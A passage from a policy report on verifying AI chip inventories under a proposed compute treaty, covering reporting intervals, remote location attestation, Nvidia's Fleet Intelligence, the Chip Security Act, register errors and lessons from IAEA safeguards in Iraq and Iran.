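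The last eight chips belong to a server from the January delivery, which arrived after the baseline count, so no inspector has seen it. The supplier may have packed 199 servers and billed for 200. The server may instead have gone to the sister site by mistake in February, or someone may have stolen it. The supplier's packing scans, the loading dock recordings and a count at the sister site should help show which of these happened. Until then, the eight chips need to stay in the register as missing, because nobody has certified their destruction.

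A missing server with eight H100s would need about four years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so there is time to investigate. But if 100 sites were each missing one, the 800 chips could together do it in about 15 days.

### How often to report

Repairs could produce most of the paperwork. If 5 percent of chips fail each year and each transfer for repair needs a separate application, a site with 100,000 chips would file about 5,000 applications a year, or 14 a day. A better rule would give operators standing permission to send a limited number of chips to approved repair shops, provided they report the serial numbers within five days.

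Waiting for approval may bother operators more than filling in forms. Article V sets no deadline for the technical body to answer, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions. In principle, China could delay a transfer between two data centers in Texas. The draft's presumption in favor of transfers within the coalition makes this less likely, but it would be safer to let a transfer go ahead if nobody objects within 14 days.

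Companies may also worry that frequent updates will expose their expansion plans. A chip agreement could follow the example of New START, which let the two governments publish certain totals but kept unique identifiers, site diagrams and exact coordinates secret unless both agreed to release them.

The same 90-day interval for every site is hard to justify. It makes sense for a cluster of 100 H100s, which would need nearly four months to complete a forbidden training run of 10^24 FLOP. But 1,000 chips taken from a site with 10,000 could complete one in less than two weeks. Large operators are also more likely to have software that tracks their hardware, and the US remote access rule already requires monthly reports from some exporters. Negotiators could keep the 90-day interval for sites below 1,000 chips, ask for monthly updates from sites with up to 10,000, and require weekly ones above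 that. The largest sites would also need cameras or resident inspectors, because 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in little more than a day, which is too fast for weekly reports to catch.

Shorter reporting intervals for large sites would give a cheat more reason to take chips from small ones. A state with 200 sites of 900 chips each could remove five from every site and collect 1,000 without touching any site that reports more than quarterly. Random visits to the smaller sites would make this riskier, especially if inspectors compared the results and noticed the same small shortfall at several sites.

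## Verifying a chip's location remotely

Even weekly reports would give an operator several days to move chips before anyone outside could know. A networked chip can answer a message in a fraction of a second, and its response time limits how far away it can be. Location attestation combines this limit with a signature from the chip. Companies already use a simpler timing test to check where a cloud provider keeps their data, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*.

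### From reply time to distance

The check needs a server at a known location, called a landmark, and a chip with a private key stored in it. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so the formula divides the time by two:

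maximum distance in kilometers = round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2 × 200

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, gives an example based on real network measurements. A Japanese company says its chip is in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka, about 400 kilometers away. The chip's reply to the landmark takes 9.33 milliseconds, so the chip can be at most 933 kilometers from Osaka, which makes it implausible that it is in China. If the company had resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the reply would take about 48.5 milliseconds. The chip could then be anywhere within 4,848 kilometers of Osaka, an area that includes both Tokyo and Shanghai, so officials couldn't rule out China.

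In both cases, network delay makes the circle much wider than necessary. Over a straight cable with no waiting, the reply from Tokyo would take 4 milliseconds instead of 9.33. Real cables take detours, and the equipment along the way adds time. The chip adds time too, and if it needed 5 milliseconds to sign its reply, the radius would grow by 500 kilometers. A landmark can reduce the problem by repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply.

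Some connections are too slow for the test to be useful. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. A reply that slow shows only that the chip is within 35,600 kilometers, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometers apart.

The result also depends on the speed used in the formula. Radio signals travel faster than light does in fiber, so a cautious official might use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300,000 kilometers per second, which nothing can exceed. The circle for the Tokyo chip would then grow to about 1,400 kilometers and include Shanghai. IAPS expects that chips that are where their owners say they are might fail this stricter test more than half the time.

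With several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. In an experiment with 167 landmarks, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) placed an older Nvidia V100 within 270 kilometers of its declared site and a B200 within 44 kilometers. The precision depended on how many landmarks were nearby. Two chips are a very small test, but both results are within the range of 10 to 1,000 kilometers that IAPS gives for such methods.

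### What a reply proves

A valid reply proves that a device with the right key was within a certain distance of the landmark at that moment. This is often enough to show that a chip isn't in China, but rarely enough to place it in a particular building. Even a radius of 44 kilometers around Johor, in Malaysia, would include Singapore.

The reply doesn't show who is using the chip or what it is running. A chip in Johor would send the same reply whether a Malaysian hospital or a company in Beijing was renting it.

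A chip that doesn't respond may be in a box, broken, on an isolated network, or in another country. Officials could test some of these chips with random return requests, which Avellar describes as a separate method. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a register and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. A chip that arrived on time was probably in the country when the request went out, even if it had never been switched on.

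As with checks inside a data center, recalling about 300 chips would probably reveal a loss of 1 percent. The disruption should be modest, since data centers replace faulty chips anyway. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. But embassy staff would have to recognize replicas and swapped serial numbers, and the method requires a register of chips to sample from.

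### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Customers install an open-source program on their servers. The program reads data from the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid, citing a technical post by the company. Operators can see how busy their chips are, how much power they draw, and where they are. The service is free, and Nvidia says it cannot switch chips off, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

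Participation was originally voluntary. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that the service would do much against smuggling, because an operator could decline to install it. In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enroll if they want to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The broader requirement that Nvidia announced on November 30 covers companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds". The announcement does not require American cloud companies to enroll, or companies that keep their chips for their own use.

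Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. That is roughly 1.4 percent of the 7 million or so Hopper and Blackwell chips the company had sold outside China by October 2025. The share is about 1 percent if Nvidia is counting each of a Blackwell chip's two dies as a GPU, as its chief executive has done. Sales since October 2025 have reduced the share further.

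The enrolled GPUs' share of all AI computing power is lower. Even if every one were a B200, 100,000 of them would equal about 230,000 H100s, less than half a percent of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents that may exist by the end of 2026. One hundred thousand is also fewer chips than smugglers took to China in 2024 alone, by CNAS's median estimate.

The new requirement should raise these figures, but Nvidia hasn't published a target. The customers who enrolled voluntarily are also unlikely to be typical, because smugglers had good reason not to enroll.

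It isn't clear how good the location data are. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia could estimate which country a chip was in from how long the chip took to communicate with the company's servers. But TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia hasn't said how it will verify locations in government audits. Signed replies with response times would give auditors separate evidence to compare with the address the operator typed in, which is only a declaration.

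Accounts also differ on who sees the data. Jacobs writes that Nvidia can tell when its chips turn up in a forbidden region, while Tom's Hardware reports that the company doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. Nvidia's announcement describes a tool customers can use to verify their products "for BIS audits". This suggests that officials would get the information when they ask for it rather than continuously.

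### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put it in the annual defense bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century. The final text was not yet public when Eastland wrote, but people familiar with the negotiations told her the changes were minimal.

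*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the House committee's version of the bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow reliable checks on whether the chips have gone to forbidden destinations. It can consist of software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, and periodic on-site audits count, so the department could comply without requiring a timing test.

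Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits don't have to be random or at short notice. The objection seems right because chips can be moved quickly, although the department could require surprise visits in its own rules.

The bill's scope also limits its use for a register. It covers chips that go abroad, but Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power is in the United States. Under the committee's wording, a chip already in Malaysia would need a mechanism only if someone transferred it again. A rule that took effect in December 2027 could therefore leave out most of the world's chips and many of those abroad.

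Supporters mainly cite the scale of smuggling. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, says the bill would stop China from illegally acquiring American chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns for the bill, responds to privacy objections by noting that a timing test reveals only a chip's approximate region. Chip companies already collect much more revealing data about their customers' hardware.

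The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that chip tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

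Less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use its location tool, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. Critics can more fairly call the method untested, because a service for willing customers provides little evidence of how it would perform against smugglers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also raises the commercial concern that built-in tracking might push foreign buyers towards chipmakers in other countries.

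### Cost and readiness

The cost is small for a company of Nvidia's size. In 2024, IAPS estimated that a system could cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, with a few dozen landmarks at most. Avellar's newer figures are under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks.

Avellar says officials could introduce the method in about a year and notes that a rudimentary version has already worked on H100s. Scher and Thiergart also consider it highly feasible but allow two to four years. They are considering international agreements, and a system that two rival governments must both trust will presumably take longer than one for export licenses.

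*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most cautious recent assessment. It judges a central timing system, backed by physical inspections, to be the most robust and feasible option, ahead of video checks and mail-in inspections. It predicts that the system would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but it also identifies "significant shortcomings" that it argues have received too little attention.

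CSET proposes letting companies try different methods before BIS settles on one. It also proposes having a certified third party run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest.

### Smugglers and states

Officials can trust that a signed reply came from a particular chip only if nobody has extracted that chip's key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access may be able to extract it. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead, and their method recognized up to 100 percent of chips in small-scale tests. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the H100's protection against reinstalling older firmware is secure enough, and think that verification could require new chips. A software update might therefore not be enough to make replies from millions of existing chips trustworthy.

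People who control the network or a landmark can also distort the timing, in some cases shifting the estimated location by hundreds of kilometers. IAPS concludes that even the best timing methods won't reliably locate every chip held by a determined adversary.

Whether flaws in a location check matter depends on who might be cheating. A cloud company that relies on its good standing with regulators has a lot to lose from one suspicious result, so even an imperfect check is likely to keep it honest. A smuggling network will spend more on deception, but it would have to keep its chips' responses plausible all the time. IAPS thinks a flawed system would probably deter most such groups, especially if a register listed where each chip should be. Near a border, a false location a few hundred kilometers from the real one might go unnoticed, but it would be hard to make a chip in Asia appear to be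 at its registered location in Canada.

Remote verification is harder against a state that doesn't mind getting caught, because it has laboratories, unlimited physical access to its own chips, and control over much of the network around them. Under an agreement between the United States and China, precise measurements would require landmarks inside both countries, where the host government could tamper with them.

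Inspectors could reduce the landmark problem by putting their own sealed server in or next to a data center. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a very close landmark can give very high precision. The paper proposes devices with much stronger physical protection for their keys. Such a device could also calculate its own position and report only that it was in a permitted area, which might make the check more acceptable at a secret site. But Scher and Thiergart observe that if hardware this secure existed, governments could use it to control what the chips do and would no longer need to know where they are.

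Until then, remote replies seem adequate for screening against commercial diversion, but not as the main evidence between rival states. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers check the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Between rivals, verifiers would have to check at least part of that sample by hand.

### A register with daily replies

Suppose a register lists 100,000 enrolled chips at 100 sites, and each chip responds to a landmark once a day. For the chips that respond, the location data are never more than about a day old, compared with up to 90 days under the draft treaty's reporting rule. If 1,000 chips at one site stopped responding on Tuesday, officials could call the operator on Wednesday and still have time to visit the site before those chips could finish a forbidden training run.

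Some chips will normally be unresponsive because of hardware faults. If 5 percent of the chips fail each year and each takes two weeks to repair or replace, about 190 will be unresponsive on any given day, or roughly two per site. An alarm for every missing response would overwhelm inspectors with reports of faulty hardware. Inspectors would have reason to call a site if 40 of its chips were unresponsive instead of the usual two, or if all its chips began to respond 10 milliseconds later than before. IAPS notes that a lasting change in response time can mean that someone has moved a chip, although it can also mean that the data center has changed its network connection.

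The replies won't reveal every move. If an operator moved 1,000 chips to a warehouse 20 kilometers away, their replies might still place them inside the same circle. The register should therefore keep separate dates for a chip's last valid reply and its last physical check. Somebody also needs to update the expected location when a chip is sold or moved, or honest transfers will look like smuggling. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for these updates, even when a chip changes hands several times.

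An agency that can visit only ten of the 100 sites in a quarter might choose the six with the strangest replies and pick the other four at random. If it visited only sites with odd data, a cheat could keep unenrolled chips, without risking a visit, at a site whose enrolled chips replied perfectly every day.

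## What outdated or wrong data do to monitoring

A register of AI chips can mislead inspectors even if nobody is cheating. Some figures may have been wrong from the start, perhaps because an owner forgot to count the chips in a storeroom. Others may have been right when counted, but the owner has bought more chips since. Even if every figure is right and current, the legal threshold may be out of date, because developers now need less computing power for the same result than they did when negotiators chose it.

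These faults need different remedies. A recount corrects a wrong figure, and more frequent updates keep a correct one current. Neither fixes an outdated threshold, which someone has to revise.

### How quickly a count ages

If computing capacity grows by a factor g each year, a count that is T years old misses this share of today's capacity:

missing share = 1 − g^(−T)

If capacity grows by a factor of g each year, a count that is T years old covers only 1/g^T of today's capacity. If g is 2.5, a year-old count covers 40 percent.

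The choice of g needs care because published growth rates measure different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, a figure that serves only as an illustration here. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the same rate for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. If sales grow steadily, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate as sales, because older chips become a small part of it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total stock tripled in 2025. The latest figure, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026, is 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity over a year.

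| Growth per year | What grew at this rate | Missing after 30 days | After 90 days | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | 7% | 20% | 37% | 60% |
| 2.6 | World computing capacity, year to late 2026 | 8% | 21% | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | World stock in 2025 | 9% | 24% | 42% | 67% |
| 4.4 | OpenAI's capacity in 2025 | 11% | 31% | 52% | 77% |

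The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's capacity rose from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025. For the world as a whole, the age of the count matters much more than the exact growth rate. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI says the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, a 90-day-old count would miss more than 10 million of them, about ten times the number Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay unaccounted for. Nearly all the missed chips would be going to ordinary data centers, but a few thousand bought for a secret data center would be hard to notice among them.

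The figures in the table are for the day before the next update, when the count is oldest. Averaged over a 90-day interval, the missing share is about 11 percent at the 2.6-fold rate. The formula assumes that officials get no information between counts, so the advance notices of transfers in the draft treaty would remove much of the undercount for honest owners. It also leaves out the opposite error, where an old list still includes chips that have left.

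The formula works badly for a single site, because sites grow in jumps. In Epoch AI's data on the largest data centers, xAI's Colossus 1 grows from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 on February 17, 2025. A perfect count on February 3 would have missed half the site's capacity two weeks later, whereas the formula predicts that it would miss 3 or 4 percent. A university cluster, though, may not change for three years.

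### Compute accounting with a wrong inventory

Compute accounting asks whether the chip time that an operator can't explain is too little for a violation. Baker and colleagues describe a version that reruns some of the declared work to see whether the operator described it truthfully. Sensors such as power meters then help estimate how much computing the data center did in total, and the declared work has to add up to that. With an inventory in place of the sensors, the calculation is:

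unexplained FLOP = (chips × hours − verified chip-hours) × 3,600 × effective FLOP/s per chip

Suppose an operator declares 100,000 H100s, which provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days, and can explain all but 100,000 of those hours. At the effective rate of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the unexplained hours amount to 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is below the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so the operator passes.

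Now suppose it also has 5,000 unrecorded H100s. In 90 days they supply another 10.8 million chip-hours, or about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is forty times the limit and about ten times the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. None of this appears in the accounts. A 5 percent inventory error has made the true unexplained amount more than a hundred times larger than the calculated one.

For a site of this size, 10^24 FLOP is 0.13 percent of a quarter's chip-hours. Detecting that much computing would require an inventory accurate to within about 130 chips and equally accurate usage logs. An error of 6 percent, which Dean and Larsen think their logging scheme could achieve with extra auditing, would leave nearly 5 × 10^25 FLOP unaccounted for. That error is far too large for the draft treaty but might be acceptable for a rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

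Power meters could help if the extra chips were in the same hall, where they would add about 5 percent to the load. This check depends on predicting a cluster's power draw from its workload and specifications, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. The specifications would presumably come from the inventory too. If the 5,000 chips were in another building, the meters in the declared building would not detect them.

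Overcounting chips, by contrast, can make an honest operator seem to be hiding a training run. If a landlord and a tenant both report the same 1,000 H100s and nobody notices, the accounts will contain 2.16 million chip-hours over 90 days that no one can explain, because the second 1,000 chips don't exist. Those chip-hours amount to almost 8 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

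Such errors matter less in a national total if they are independent. If 100 sites have 10,000 chips each and every count is off by about 100 in one direction or the other, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about 1,000 chips, or 0.1 percent. But if every operator leaves out 100 spares because the official form doesn't mention them, the total is 10,000 too low, and the shortfall grows with each additional site.

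The largest errors come from leaving out whole sites. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) describes how inspectors learned after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had run an extensive secret nuclear weapons program, some of it near research under safeguards. They had learned very little about it from accurate records of Iraq's declared material. The next year, they found that North Korea was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced. In 1993 the IAEA began working to test whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement giving inspectors access to more places and information.

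### How much warning an update gives

An update is useful as a warning only if it arrives before a violation is finished. The table shows how many H100s it would take to reach various limits between two updates, again at 10^15 FLOP/s per chip.

| Limit on a training run | Updates every 90 days | Every 30 days | Every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 130 | 390 | 1,650 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,300 | 3,900 | 16,500 |
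| 10^26 FLOP | 13,000 | 39,000 | 165,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 130,000 | 390,000 | 1.65 million |

Any cluster larger than the number in the table could start training just after one update and cross the limit before the next. The draft treaty's 90-day rule would therefore give decent warning under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but very little under the draft's actual limit of 10^24. Real warning times are shorter because somebody has to compare the figures and arrange a visit. If that took 20 days, the number in the first row would fall from 130 chips to about 105.

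At the largest sites, periodic reports give almost no warning before a training run crosses a compute limit. Epoch AI puts the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If all of them worked on one run at this rate, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 11 minutes and 10^27 in about eight days. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the time it needs to cross any fixed limit has halved at the same pace. At such sites, inspectors have to monitor what the chips are doing, and the register mainly helps them notice chips that have left or never arrived.

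Nuclear inspectors have worked with this problem for decades. The IAEA's glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. For example, the amount is 8 kilograms for plutonium, and for highly enriched uranium it is enough to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The glossary also gives estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon. The inspectors' standard goals for how quickly to detect a sudden diversion roughly correspond to these times.

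| Material | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same, as pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The goals can be looser in countries where the agency has concluded there is no undeclared material. Even the standard one-month goal is longer than the week or so that a state with metal might need, so the agency accepts that it could sometimes be too late. It relies partly on deterrence through the risk of early detection, which the glossary calls "essentially non-quantifiable".

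A chip treaty could set its intervals in the same way. For a 90-day interval and a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the significant quantity would be 130 H100s. The method would work less well for chips than for nuclear material, for two reasons. A working cluster needs no conversion, so a violator could start using it the same day. Chips and training methods also improve every year, while the time needed to make a bomb part from a given material changes slowly.

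### When the threshold ages

The table shows how a limit of 10^24 FLOP would become outdated if the computation needed for a given result fell by a factor of three each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite.

| Years after signing | FLOP for the same result | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Time needed by 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 130 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 43 | 8 months |
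| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 14 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 5 | 27 days |

Two years after signing, an undeclared group of 16 chips could get in less than three months a result that would once have taken it two years. This assumes that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year. That rate is uncertain, but even if the compute needed only halved each year, the 16 chips could get the result in about six months by then. A recount wouldn't reveal the problem, since the owner is obeying the rule and the register is correct.

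Cheaper hardware adds to this. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, the capacity of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $150,000 in 2028. More people could then buy enough for a violation.

The obvious response is to lower the threshold, which the draft treaty allows, but some forms of monitoring would work better at a lower threshold than others. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden data centers to fail first. Tracking new chips from the factory and monitoring declared facilities should keep working for longer, since officials follow each chip individually. Both would still cost more, because more owners would be able to break the agreement.

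A lower threshold also brings in owners who were never in the register. If the threshold fell from 16 chips to 8, an owner with 12 would have to declare them for the first time. Inspectors would have no earlier count to compare with, so they could not tell whether the owner had 15 the month before. It might be worth asking small owners for a simple, unverified declaration from the beginning, so that some record exists when the threshold changes.

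Thresholds can also become too broad. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, a reporting threshold equal to the largest training run in one year would be a twenty-fifth of the largest run two years later. Rules written for one or two companies would apply to many more, and the agency would have to read all their reports.

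### How the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium

The IAEA's experience in Iran is the clearest recent case of inspectors losing the ability to keep a good record current. The gaps began in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to the workshops where it makes, assembles and tests centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In June 2022, it removed some of the agency's surveillance cameras. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there, so their records of the uranium stayed fairly good while their records of the centrifuges became increasingly outdated.

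On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined on June 22. By the end of the month, the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

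An agreement in September 2025 let inspectors back into some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile* (2025), the agency had told its members by November that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the material at the affected facilities. The agency also asked for the special report that Iran owes after events such as attacks or earthquakes. Later that month, Iran declared the September agreement void. Inspections stopped again after new American and Israeli attacks began on February 28, 2026.

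The IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, describes the effects of this. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location, but inspectors visited only one site during the reporting period, the Bushehr power plant. The agency could not give the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, or the number of centrifuges. It also could not tell whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium.

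The agency still has a precise figure for the most sensitive part of the stockpile, 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, but it is for June 13, 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, and the other 8 kilograms are an estimate. At 60 percent enrichment, that amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that the agency's latest assessment, dated November 13, 2026, still uses the figure of 440.9 kilograms. It adds 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium whose whereabouts are also unknown. The last figures were seventeen months old, for a material that inspectors would normally want to check every month. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion".

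The old record of where Iran keeps its uranium may well be right, but nobody outside Iran can confirm it. In June, Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still where it had been before the bombing, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. In commercial satellite images, the agency had seen regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored some of the material, but such images can't show what the vehicles carried.

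CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the IAEA as saying that it doesn't know the exact location of Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether the plant contains nuclear material. Iran had declared the plant without giving inspectors enough information to find it on their own. A chip register should therefore reject any new site submitted without an address or coordinates.

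Iran argues that it can't resume normal inspections while the United States threatens further attacks. A chip treaty would face the same difficulty if somebody bombed a data center, or if a government feared that inspectors' site plans would help an enemy bomb one. The draft's rule for emergency moves would cover chips that an operator evacuates. Chips under a collapsed roof would be harder to account for and might stay on the register as "present" for years.

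Such a gap would be harder to recover from with chips in one important way, because recounting them wouldn't show what they had been used for in the meantime. If Iran had enriched some of its uranium further, inspectors could measure that when they returned.

### Misdirected inspections and false alarms

Bad data also waste inspectors' time. Suppose an agency monitors 1,000 sites, ten of which are cheating, and can make 20 extra visits each quarter to sites where the figures don't match. Cheating causes a mismatch nine times out of ten, but clerical errors also cause one at 5 percent of the honest sites. The agency has about 59 mismatches to investigate, 50 of them innocent, and its 20 visits will uncover three cheats on average. If better record-keeping cut the error rate at honest sites to 1 percent, there would be only about 19 mismatches, and the agency could visit every one and find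 nine of the ten cheats.

A cheat can make the same calculation. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. In the example, a cheat's chance of getting caught in a given quarter is 90 percent with good records and about 31 percent with poor ones. If the penalty is twice the expected gain, the chance has to be above 50 percent to deter the cheat. Poor records therefore fail to deter the cheat, even with the same number of inspectors.

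Each additional quarter would give the agency another chance to catch cheating. With poor records, it would have a 77 percent chance of catching cheating that continued for a year. But 1,000 H100s could finish a forbidden run and be back in their racks within weeks.

Cankaya writes mostly about automated checks of what chips compute, but his point about false alarms also applies to inventories. Inspectors can't tell from a mismatch alone whether it is a mistake or a lie. If they routinely accept "clerical error" as an explanation, cheats will use it. In the example, accepting it half the time would reduce a cheat's chance of being caught when records are poor from 31 to about 15 percent. If governments treat every mistake as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war as a warning against escalating on ambiguous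 evidence. Inspectors in Iraq had made the opposite error before 1991, when they overlooked a real weapons program.

He suggests testing a system beforehand to learn what its usual false alarms look like, and agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice. For a chip register, an operator might first get a few days to correct the entry with receipts, then face a recount of the site, and then a challenge inspection. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as itself a violation, so an operator couldn't escape a finding by saying nothing.

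Some rules can't be applied without accurate data. A data center whose records show Chinese companies using 700 H100s, or 11.1 million TPP, is below the 12-million trigger in the American remote access rule. But if that number could be off by 10 percent, the true figure could be between 10 million and 12.2 million, and neither the operator nor the government can tell whether the data center needs a license. A limit can be enforced only on companies whose recorded figures differ from it by more than the possible error. Where records don't exist, as with those of Chinese customers in Malaysia, officials can't even tell which companies are close to the limit.

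### How useful partial data are

One could argue that monitoring doesn't need a complete register, because large sites and companies hold most of the capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A regulator could therefore learn a great deal by asking these five companies.

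Incomplete data also describe the industry reasonably well. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but they consider its overall distribution broadly representative. They put the American share at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent. Epoch AI's separate estimate, based on trade and production data, is 72 percent for the United States and 10 percent for China. The estimates agree more closely on the United States than on China, where operators publish less.

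How complete and current a register must be for enforcement depends on the compute limit. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days takes about 130,000 H100-equivalents, and a site that large draws roughly 130 megawatts. Few organizations could assemble one, and satellite imagery would probably reveal it. An up-to-date register of only the largest sites would therefore be good enough to enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP, at least until better training methods reduced the number of chips needed.

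If training runs of 10^24 FLOP were forbidden, inspectors couldn't use even a nearly complete register to show that no violation had taken place. A register covering 99 percent of 50 million H100-equivalents would miss 500,000, enough for nearly 3,900 separate clusters of 130, each able to finish a forbidden run within a quarter. High coverage would still help inspectors by leaving them fewer chips to look for.

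The kinds of sites missing from the data may also change once a rule depends on it. If a treaty covered only sites above 100 megawatts, anyone planning a secret training run would know to stay below that size, and the clusters inspectors most wanted to find would gradually become a larger share of the uncovered sites.
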